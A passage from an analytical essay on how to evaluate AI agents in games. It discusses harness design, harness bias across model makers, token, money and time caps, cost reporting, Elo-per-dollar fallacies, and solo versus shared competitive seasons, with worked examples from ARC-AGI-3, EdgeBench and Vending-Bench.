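The harness's second job is to control what the model keeps from earlier turns. The official harness dropped the oldest messages when the history was full and discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary.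 With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change.

A harness can also keep a full log of the game and let the agent search it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single log file to an ordinary coding agent. The harness writes every board, action and outcome to the file, and the agent looks things up with search commands or code. With GPT-5.5, the average score over 25 public games rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Without the log, the agent could still write its own notes, and it used 59% of its tool calls to manage files, compared with 19% with the log.

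The log helped most when the current board did not show how the game worked. In one maze game, where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. Memory can also help across games. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row. Its best progress score averaged 24.5% when it kept the log from one game to the next and 13.5% when it had no log.

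Tools determine how much use an agent can make of that memory. With the log available throughout, Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 progressively more tools:

| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search by text pattern | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with the full set of tools and no log. Most of the gain came from Python, which let the agent compare hundreds of boards or test a theory of the rules against everything that had happened.

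Retries are easy to overlook. Suppose a game lasts 200 turns, 2% of a model's replies are unusable, perhaps because of formatting mistakes, and one unusable reply ends the run. The model has less than a 2% chance of reaching the end. If the harness prompts the model once more after each failure, and the second attempt fails independently 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 92%. Real harnesses do this. For example, the one in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reminds the model to write its list of moves if the file is missing.

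Evaluators can also repeat whole runs and keep the best result. Over five attempts, this raised GPT-5.5's score with the log from 41.2% to 60.1%. Nobody can replay a shared season, so a best-of-five score is a poor guide to how well an agent would do in one.

Finally, a harness may let the agent run programs between calls to the model. In the two-block maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a small simulation of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. The developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 little more than a coding environment, a command for making moves and a log. The model wrote 269 programs in one pass through the 25 public games, according to 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report. The pass cost $540 in total.

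Several of these differences are larger in a live world. ARC Prize found that keeping the reasoning and using compaction made GPT-6 Astra's runs about 3.7 times faster. That speed earns no reward in a puzzle that stays the same while the agent thinks. In a seven-hour live season, though, an agent that needs 30 seconds per decision makes 840 decisions, while one 3.7 times faster makes about 3,100 and can reach the ore first.

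### One harness for every model

A common harness gives every model the same observations, tools and instructions, so no team can win by building better software around its model. The organiser also has to build and check only one harness instead of 14.

The harness can be very simple. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the best score was 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, compares this setup to a person walking into a test centre without preparation, and argues that a truly general AI should not need help designed for a particular task.

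The paper calls this testing without a harness, but some software still has to decide what the model sees and remembers. The same software can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning during a long task. A harness that deletes that reasoning puts such a model in conditions it wasn't trained for. A model that writes its plans in its visible replies would lose much less.

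A common harness can instead be a full coding agent, such as Claude Code in ASIWorld. Lin and colleagues also set reasoning effort to "high" for every model and used the same compaction limit. These controls are sensible, though "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning for different companies' models. The larger concern is that Claude Code may favor Claude models, since Anthropic develops them together. The three Claude models took the top three places.

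This was probably not luck, since a random order would have put those three models in the top three places only 1 time in 364. There are at least two other explanations. Claude Code may bring out more of Claude's ability than of other models', or the Claude models may simply be better at this game. Either would produce the same ranking, and the two can't be separated using this season's results because no model played in a second harness.

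The rest of the table doesn't settle whether Claude Code favored Claude models either. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder came close behind, so Claude Code clearly did not prevent other companies' models from playing well, but they might have done better in another harness. The Claude sweep also depends on the weighting, since with equal weights only one of the top three is a Claude model. A test for bias would have to rerun some of the leading models in a different harness and see whether Claude's advantage shrinks.

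### Letting companies or engineers choose

The second option is to run each model in the harness its maker recommends. This is closer to how people use the models, since a customer who chooses GPT-6 Astra for a long project will usually use OpenAI's tools with it. Fox and colleagues did this in their main tests, running GPT models in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude models in Claude Code. An evaluator who wants to know which product to buy should probably do the same.

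The results then compare packages, and a company could tune its package to the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a boundary in response to OpenAI's results. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He says that using different settings for different companies still creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost. The rule is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company tried out a general feature on similar games before releasing it.

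The third option is to allow the best harness anyone can build. This shows what people can already achieve with a model, which matters to anyone trying to anticipate what agents will soon do in practice. Companies also later build some outside techniques into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps.

But an open contest also measures the skill of the engineers. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that results from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. However, the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the help did carry over, but very unevenly.

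Fox and colleagues, from the same Duke team, later averaged 97.4% across the 25 games with their log and Claude Fable 5, counting the better score when they attempted a game twice. No game can have scored zero, because a single zero would have limited the average to 96%. The team had improved its harness but also used a much stronger model, so the result doesn't show which of the two solved the remaining games.

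For a live contest between models, a common harness is the best starting point because the organiser can inspect it and keep it fixed. Open entry would add other differences, such as how much each operator coaches an agent. The organiser should still check whether the common harness favours some models, and GPT-6 Astra shows how large that effect can be.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra under two harnesses, which people usually describe as a neutral one and OpenAI's. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% under ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which adds two features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations: keeping the model's private reasoning between moves, and compaction. OpenAI had tested the same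 two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The two scores come from the same task set, the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does send to the companies' models during testing. They do not come from the same effort setting. The 62.7% is Astra's result at maximum effort, while the 99.9% is from the "high" setting, two levels lower. ARC Prize publishes the full set of results, to which the last column adds the difference in percentage points:

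| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

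The harness makes a large difference at every setting, and it also changes how much reasoning effort matters. Moving from low to maximum effort more than triples the score in the Standard harness but adds less than one point in the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to think hard on every turn to work out the game afresh. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. That might explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

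The budgets were not equal, but extra spending can't explain the Provider Adapter runs' higher scores, because those runs cost less at every setting. ARC Prize's post gives no common limit on tokens or money. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a Semi-Private run at $10,000, but all 12 of these runs cost more.

Several other teams reported near-perfect scores with their own harnesses, some of them before Astra's. Zeng, Wang and colleagues published theirs in July. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. Berman's and NVIDIA's results followed in August, and the Strands Agents result came after Astra's. All of these are on the 25 public games:

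| Harness | Model | Score | Attempts per game | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% | Up to two | $6,447 for the runs kept |
| Berman | Claude Opus 5 | 96.2% | One | $540 |
| NVIDIA | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fox and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 94.6% | One | $1,500 |

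These scores can't be compared directly with Astra's because the task sets, number of attempts and spending all differ. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. It is unclear which task set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, 13.3% against 7.8%.

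Anyone can also study the public games before building a harness. To make this point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. That doesn't mean the other teams did anything similar. Several unrelated harnesses reached the same level with Claude Opus 5, which is good evidence that the model can solve these games with the right support. The model's official score was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But NVIDIA warns against treating the difference between that score and its own as AVO's contribution, because the effort setting and the whole evaluation setup also changed.

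By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all close to the maximum in ARC Prize's *Results*: GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter for its perfect score. When a harness brings every model close to the maximum, the scores show little difference between them. A live contest avoids this particular problem because a harness that improves every model also strengthens each model's opponents.

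### Two models in two harnesses

Testing every model with every harness separates the model's contribution from the harness's. The smallest such test has two models and two harnesses. The numbers in this example are invented average scores out of 100 in a trading game. The plain harness supplies only the latest observation and a few notes, and the rich harness adds a full log and a way to run programs.

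| Invented scores | Plain harness | Rich harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 84 | 62 |
| Average | 45 | 77 | 61 |

Three calculations summarise the table:

Model effect (A minus B) = 60 − 62 = −2

Harness effect (rich minus plain) = 77 − 45 = 32

Interaction = (50 − 40) − (70 − 84) = 10 + 14 = 24

The model effect is B's small average lead. The harness effect is much larger, so an agent's harness predicts its score better than its model does. The interaction is the change in A's lead over B between the two harnesses. A leads by 10 points with the plain harness but trails by 14 with the rich one, because the extra tools add 44 points to B's score and only 20 to A's.

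In this case, A is better for someone who can provide only the plain harness, and B is better for someone who can provide the rich one. B's average lead of two points depends on weighting the harnesses equally, which has no special justification. If more than about 58% of the intended uses involve the plain harness, A has the higher weighted average.

An interaction does not always reverse the order of the models. If M is the model effect and I the interaction, A's lead is M + I/2 in the plain harness and M − I/2 in the rich one. These have opposite signs only when I is more than twice the size of M. Had model B scored 68 with the rich harness, A would have led by 10 points in the plain harness and by 2 in the rich one. The model effect would be 6 and the interaction 8, which is less than twice 6, so the harness would change the size of A's lead but not the order.

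Published comparisons often fill in only two of the four cells, and sometimes those two differ in both model and harness. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, which led to headlines that Sol had beaten Opus 5. That is like comparing model B in the rich harness with model A in the plain one. In the invented table, that difference is 34 points, although B leads by at most 14 when both models use the same harness. The real scores also came from different games, with Sol tested on the public ones and Opus 5 on the Semi-Private ones.

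Berman's runs come closer to filling the missing cells. With the same simple setup, Opus 5 scored 96.2% in Claude Code and Sol scored 73.7% in Codex. Opus 5 led by 22.5 points, compared with 22.4 in the official results. If the two sets of results were comparable, the interaction between model and software would be almost zero, and Opus 5 would be the better model at these games. The task sets and effort settings differed, so the close match may be a coincidence, but there is no sign that the ranking reverses.

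Fox and colleagues ran a cleaner test, playing the same games with and without the log. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by between 15.7 and 21.0 points. The gains of any two models therefore differed by at most 5.3 points, much less than the gains themselves. Some harness features may help most models by similar amounts, in which case a common harness ranks them fairly even if it makes every score too low. OpenAI's two settings could help some models more than others, because they restore something that a particular company's models were trained to use.

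Scores near the maximum can produce an interaction that means very little. If the rich harness raised A from 50 to 99 and B from 40 to 98, the table would show a nine-point interaction only because neither model had more room to improve. Evaluators should therefore look at the four scores as well as the three calculated effects.

They also need repeated runs. Suppose each score in the table came from one season, and results typically varied by 10 points from one season to the next. The standard error, which describes the typical error due to chance, would be 10 points for the model effect but 20 for the interaction, so an interaction of 24 would be weak evidence. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a model effect takes four times as many seasons, so reducing its standard error to 10 would take four independent seasons for each combination, or 16 in all.

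An organiser doesn't have to run every entrant in a second harness. In ASIWorld, Claude Opus 5 finished 2.7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, so their order would reverse if a second harness helped Gemini by three points more than it helped Claude. Running only those two models in both harnesses would directly test whether their order was due to Claude Code, and would be much cheaper than running all 14 agents again.

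## Setting and reporting the budget

The same model in the same harness can get very different scores if one run has a budget of $50 and another has $500. An organiser therefore has to decide what to limit and how tightly, and then publish what each agent used.

### Four kinds of cap

Organisers can cap tokens, money, clock time or game actions. Capping one makes the agents equal in that respect but leaves them unequal in the other three.

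A token cap favours models that get a lot done with few tokens, whatever those tokens cost, while a money cap favours cheap models, which can think longer or make more attempts for the same sum. Figures from Game Arena show that the two caps can favour different models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the average tokens and cost per turn for each model in each game. The last two columns below show how many turns four of the models could play under two possible caps, calculated from the paper's chess figures.

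| Model | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn | Turns for 1 million tokens | Turns for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2,993 | 2.70¢ | 334 | 370 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4,585 | 0.21¢ | 218 | about 4,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6,684 | 30.67¢ | 150 | 33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 29,989 | 17.19¢ | 33 | 58 |

Astra gets more than four times as many turns as Grok 4.7 under the token cap, but Grok gets almost 80% more turns than Astra under the money cap.

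An organiser who caps tokens also has to say which tokens count. In the Minecraft run with four Gemini agents, the models read about 1.35 billion tokens and wrote about 16 million, according to Faldor and colleagues. Almost 99% of the tokens were input, and much of that was the same history sent again with each call. A cap on all tokens would mainly have limited how much history the agents could carry from call to call, while a cap on output would have limited their reasoning and writing.

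A cap on wall-clock time favours fast models, because a slow model loses turns while it thinks. Each Minecraft agent had a program running only about 40% of the time. Over 27 hours, that leaves about 16 hours per agent for reading results, thinking and writing the next program. Such delays would do more harm in a trading game, where rivals would get richer in the meantime, than in Minecraft, where the dragon gained nothing from them.

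An action cap, by contrast, favours models that reason at length before each move, however slow or expensive they are, because thinking doesn't count towards the cap. In ASIWorld, a cap of 2,000 actions would not have affected Gemini 4 Argon, which took 1,935, but it would have stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 about a ninth of the way through its 18,439 actions. The organiser also has to decide whether a program that makes 300 moves counts as one action or 300.

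In a shared season, all the agents start and stop together, so their running time is already capped. If the organiser wants a second limit, money is usually a better choice than tokens, because a token can cost over 100 times more from one model than from another. But prices change, so the organiser should publish the token counts as well.

### What a higher token cap reveals

Low token caps used to do little harm, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely helped. This changed for frontier models in late 2025, at least on hacking tasks, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher cap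 cost about $10 on average.

AISI's researchers then tested whether this was also true of other kinds of work in a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of those runs the researchers told the agent whether each answer was right. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the harness used compaction. Adding earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million.

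The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest cap that evaluators usually set and the cap in the study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual cap (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
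| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual caps are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on both rose by about 25% when the cap was raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception, because raising its cap more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

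Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so a low cap can make old and new models look more alike than they are. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The newer models did not consistently use fewer tokens.

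A low cap can still make sense. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit in some of its tests because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for anyone to estimate the longest task they could do. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates their ability. Such a limit is less necessary in a live contest, because stronger opponents keep the game difficult.

None of these tests was a contest, and some of the gains may not carry over to one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher cap added 15.5 points when agents were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not. A game gives plenty of feedback, but an agent in a persistent world can't take back a bad trade and submit another. Extra tokens should help most with work an agent can check before it acts, such as testing a program or comparing routes.

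### How scores grow over time

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company ByteDance, measured the budget in hours. It gave agents 134 long tasks, including eight games. Agents could submit work repeatedly and receive a score or other feedback each time. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on every task. Four of them also worked for 28 hours on each of 80 tasks, and two for 72 hours on each of 18 tasks. The study covers about 38,000 hours.

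Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β]

Here S(t) is the score after t hours. S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to get halfway there, and β controls how sharply the score rises around that time.

A hypothetical model with S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1 scores 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 53.3 after 16. Doubling the time from two hours to four adds 10 points, while doubling it from eight to 16 adds only 5.3. Very early doublings also add little, with a gain of 5.3 points between 15 and 30 minutes. On a graph that gives each doubling of time the same width, the curve looks like a stretched S. The middle is nearly straight, which matches the equal gain per doubling that AISI found on hacking tasks.

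The log-sigmoid fits very well, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the general shape than for this exact formula.

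The formula is also a poor guide to a single season of one game because it describes averages over many tasks. Zhu and colleagues found long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual tasks. The Minecraft agents hit such a plateau when they made little progress against the dragon for eight hours. The curve also tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, so it doesn't fit a measure like a trader's wealth, which can.

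Agents gained more from one long run than from repeated short attempts. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Newer models also improved their scores faster. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the average gain in two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025.

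A clock cap also counts service outages against a model. GPT-5.4 had far more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. Zhu and colleagues consider this appropriate because agents doing real work face outages too. Counting outages makes sense for someone choosing a service, but it is a poor way to compare the models themselves. The organiser of a live season could pause the world for everyone during an outage, or at least publish a log of the interruptions.

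### When the cap decides the winner

The five models in EdgeBench kept the same order from two hours to 12, although GLM-5.1 cut GPT-5.4's lead from 3.7 points to 1.9. In other cases the order can depend on the cap. Suppose that the scores of two invented models follow log-sigmoid curves, with dollars in place of hours and β = 1. Model A approaches 50 points and gets halfway there for $10. Model B approaches 80 points but needs $50 to get halfway. If x is the amount spent:

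A's score = 50 / (1 + 10/x)

B's score = 80 / (1 + 50/x)

| Spending cap | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| $50 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| $100 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| $500 | 49.0 | 72.7 |

The curves cross at about $57, so A would win with a $50 cap and B would win with a $100 cap. A company that knew both curves could argue for the cap that favoured its own model.

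Evaluators can instead fix the score and compare what each model spends to reach it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes both approaches. In this example, A reaches 40 points for $40 and B needs $50. But B reaches 60 points for $150 and A never reaches 60, so which model does better depends on the target score. METR concludes that a single score is enough when the curves have levelled off, but not when they are still rising. If they are still rising, the organiser can publish the whole curve, or at least the scores at two or three caps.

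An agent with a $500 budget may play differently over its first $50 than an agent that knows it has only $50. Running each agent once with $500 and recording its score as it passes $50 is cheaper than separate runs, but that score may differ from the score in a $50 run. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, since someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day. It adds that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

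In a live contest, a higher cap also makes an agent's opponents stronger, so an agent could play better with $500 than with $50 and still finish lower. The organiser can check whether this happens by running the same entrants for some seasons at each cap.

### Comparing costs across games

A platform with several games needs a way to combine their costs. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 4.03¢ a turn in Game Arena's word-association game and 42.85¢ in Lines of Action, a board game. In a plain average, the expensive games would count for far more than the cheap ones. Plomecka and colleagues therefore begin by dividing a model's cost per turn in each game, C, by the average for all models in that game, C̄:

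ρ = C / C̄

The Relative Cost Index, I, is the geometric mean of these ratios over all G games:

I = exp[(1/G) × Σ ln ρ] = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_G)^(1/G)

Suppose the average turn costs 2¢ in one game and 20¢ in another. A model that costs 1¢ per turn in the first and 40¢ in the second has ratios of 0.5 and 2. Its index is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, which makes it an average-cost model. If longer descriptions in the second game doubled every model's cost there, the index would stay the same.

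However, someone who plays equal numbers of turns in the two games will pay 20.5¢ a turn on average for this model, 86% more than the overall average of 11¢. The index compares models fairly across games, but it doesn't predict total spending. It also doesn't account for match length. In Game Arena, each side makes about 258 model calls in a poker match. As a result, poker made up about 20% of the matches but 72.5% of the evaluation's $1.438 million cost.

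A model is on the cost frontier if no other model is both cheaper and higher rated. Six of Game Arena's 39 models are on it. Plomecka and colleagues convert the index to cents by multiplying it by 7.94¢, the average cost of a turn. On that scale, the frontier runs from GPT-6 Luna at 0.13¢ to Gemini 4 Carbon at 27.74¢. Claude Fable 5.2 is not on the frontier because Gemini 4 Argon has a slightly higher rating and costs 7.24¢, compared with Fable's 13.17¢. The difference in rating is within the margin of error, so Fable could join the frontier after more matches.

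A model can be on the frontier without being a good choice. GPT-6 Luna has the lowest rating of all 39 models and is on the frontier only because no model is cheaper. The frontier is more useful for ruling models out, since a buyer who cares only about these games and prices has little reason to choose a model that is clearly off it.

### Why Elo per dollar is meaningless

LLM Skirmish (2026), a contest in which models write programs that fight each other, divides each model's rating by its cost. It reports that GPT-5.2 earned almost 1.7 times as many Elo points per dollar as Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a rating of 1778 and cost $4.12 a round, or 432 points per dollar. GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1625, so the reported ratio implies that it cost about $2.22 a round, or 732 points per dollar.

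These ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result between the players. Opus's lead of 153 points means that it should score about 71% against GPT-5.2. It would mean exactly the same if the ratings were 778 and 625, because the scale has no fixed zero. Game Arena, for example, gives the weakest model in each game a rating of zero. Subtracting the same number from both ratings therefore changes nothing about the players, but it changes their Elo per dollar:

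| Subtracted from both ratings | Opus 4.5, points per dollar | GPT-5.2, points per dollar | GPT-5.2 divided by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 732 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 189 | 282 | 1.49 |
| 1,500 | 67 | 56 | 0.83 |

In the last row, Opus 4.5 has become the better value. Adding a very large number to both ratings would bring the final column close to 1.86, the ratio of Opus's cost to the other model's. The mistake is the same as saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, a ratio that changes when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

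Unlike ratings, wins have a true zero, so it makes sense to divide cost by them. Over 25 rounds, Opus 4.5 won 85 matches at about $1.21 each, and GPT-5.2 won 68 at about $0.82 each. Grok 4.1 Fast cost 1/37 as much per round as Opus and about seven cents per win, but it lost 61% of its matches, so cost per win is useful only alongside the win rate. Differences in rating can also be compared with cost, because they don't depend on where the zero is. Opus rated 153 points higher than GPT-5.2 and cost $1.90 more per round, which is about 80 points per extra dollar.

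### What the Minecraft run cost

Even a dollar figure depends on which prices and activity it includes. Faldor and colleagues estimated the $520 for the Minecraft run from the token counts and Google's introductory list price for Gemini 4 Argon. At the standard price, the same tokens would cost $1,040. Both figures cover only the four players until the dragon died. The session also included a fifth agent, which watched for cheating but did not play, and another day of activity after the win. With those, the cost was $810 at the introductory price and $1,620 at the standard one. The highest of these figures for the same session is more than three times the lowest.

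The $520 estimate includes the cost of failures within the run, such as the agents' many deaths and the 22% of their programs that ended in an error. It leaves out the game server, the separate cloud machine that each agent ran on, the work of developing the harness, and the time researchers spent monitoring the run and reviewing its logs. It also uses list prices, which can be above or below what Google paid to run the model. METR recommends counting every cost of reaching a result, including any experiments along the way.

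This was the team's first launch, so there were no failed ones to add. But one success doesn't show how often the same setup would succeed. AISI describes a measure, proposed by the security company Irregular, that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If the setup won one run in four and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each win would cost an average of $2,080. Likewise, a team that enters ten seasons and publishes its best result should report what all ten cost.

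Token counts are the most useful part of a cost report, because readers can use them to estimate what the same run would cost after a price change, or what the same number of tokens would cost with another model. The counts should separate new input, output and cached input (text that the provider has already processed and usually charges less for). Faldor and colleagues report that their run with a Google model used 1.35 billion input tokens, 91% of them from the cache, and 16 million output tokens, including 4 million of private reasoning, over about 24,000 model calls.

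## Putting rival models in the same world

Even when all agents have the same harness and budget, an agent's score in a shared world depends on who else is playing. An agent that trades well alone may do badly next to a rival that undercuts its prices, and replacing that rival can change how the remaining agents rank.

### How rivals change a score

In the invented space trading game, suppose agent A carries its ore in unarmed ships while agent B spends some of its money on escorts. When each plays alone, A finishes with 1,000 credits and B with 900. If a third agent joins them and raids cargo ships, A might lose 400 credits and B only 100, which puts B ahead by 800 to 600. If the third agent trades peacefully instead, A would probably stay ahead. A and B play the same way in both seasons, so their ranking depends on how the third agent plays.

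Rivals can have this effect without attacking, by buying up the cheapest ore, starting a price war or agreeing to keep an agent out of a market. Alliances make scores especially hard to interpret, because two weak agents that share their ore may both finish above a stronger one that works alone.

In a real-time game, rivals can also take advantage of slow thinking. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had 19 agent configurations play each other once at StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game, for a total of 171 matches. Older models tended to play as if the game waited for them, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of its 18 matches at medium effort but only 11 at extra high effort, where it also gave fewer commands per minute. A difference of two wins could easily be chance, and more thinking doesn't always hurt, since GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of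 its matches at extra high effort.

In a shared world, it also matters whether agents are trying to earn as much as possible or to finish first. Suppose an agent can spend 200 credits on a raid that costs its closest rival 500. The raid lowers the agent's balance but improves its position against that rival by 300 credits. A price agreement that earns every agent an extra 300 credits raises all the balances but leaves the ranking unchanged. The organiser should tell the agents which goal counts, because an agent that pursues the wrong one will look worse than it is.

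### Solo runs, shared runs and fixed opponents

An organiser can avoid all of this by giving each agent its own copy of the world. Solo runs are independent, so five runs count as five observations. Their results also stay useful for longer, because when a new model comes out, the organiser only has to run that model and can compare it with results from months earlier.

Shared seasons give less information for the money, because a season counts as roughly one observation however many agents take part. Each season also covers only one of many possible line-ups. Ten models can form 120 groups of three, so an organiser can usually afford to run only a few and has to hope the others would have given similar results.

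A test against fixed opponents falls between the two. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, then measures how often it beats a roster of programs written by people. Every model faces the same roster, which provides a fixed reference point for comparing scores. GPT-6 Astra came first but won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs, leaving plenty of room for later models to improve on its score. However, models can learn to beat the particular programs on a fixed roster. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the roster's seven strongest programs. Fixed programs also can't negotiate or change their plans in response to what a model is doing.

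| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Can the model manage a long project, and is it better than last year's models? | Solo runs |
| How strong is it against opposition of known strength? | Fixed opponents |
| What does it do when others can undercut, deceive or help it? | Shared seasons |
| How much does competition reduce its score? | Solo runs and shared seasons in the same world |

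Most organisers should run both solo games and shared seasons, with the same harness and budget, and use the solo runs as the main comparison of ability. They should rotate the line-ups in the shared seasons so that no model's ranking depends on one favourable set of rivals.

When an agent scores lower in a shared world than it did alone, part of the drop comes from more agents competing for the same customers, and part may come from these particular rivals being unusually good or aggressive. To separate the two effects, the organiser could add some seasons with the same number of agents, all running the same model.

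### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is the best-documented case because it has both solo and competitive versions. In the original solo test, Petersson (2025) found that the best models of the time usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some runs the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and in others it fell into long loops of irrelevant messages and rarely recovered. Such breakdowns would be a serious problem in a shared season, because the failing agent's customers would go to its rivals.

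Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders from them by email, moves the deliveries from a storage room into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It can also take notes and set reminders. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

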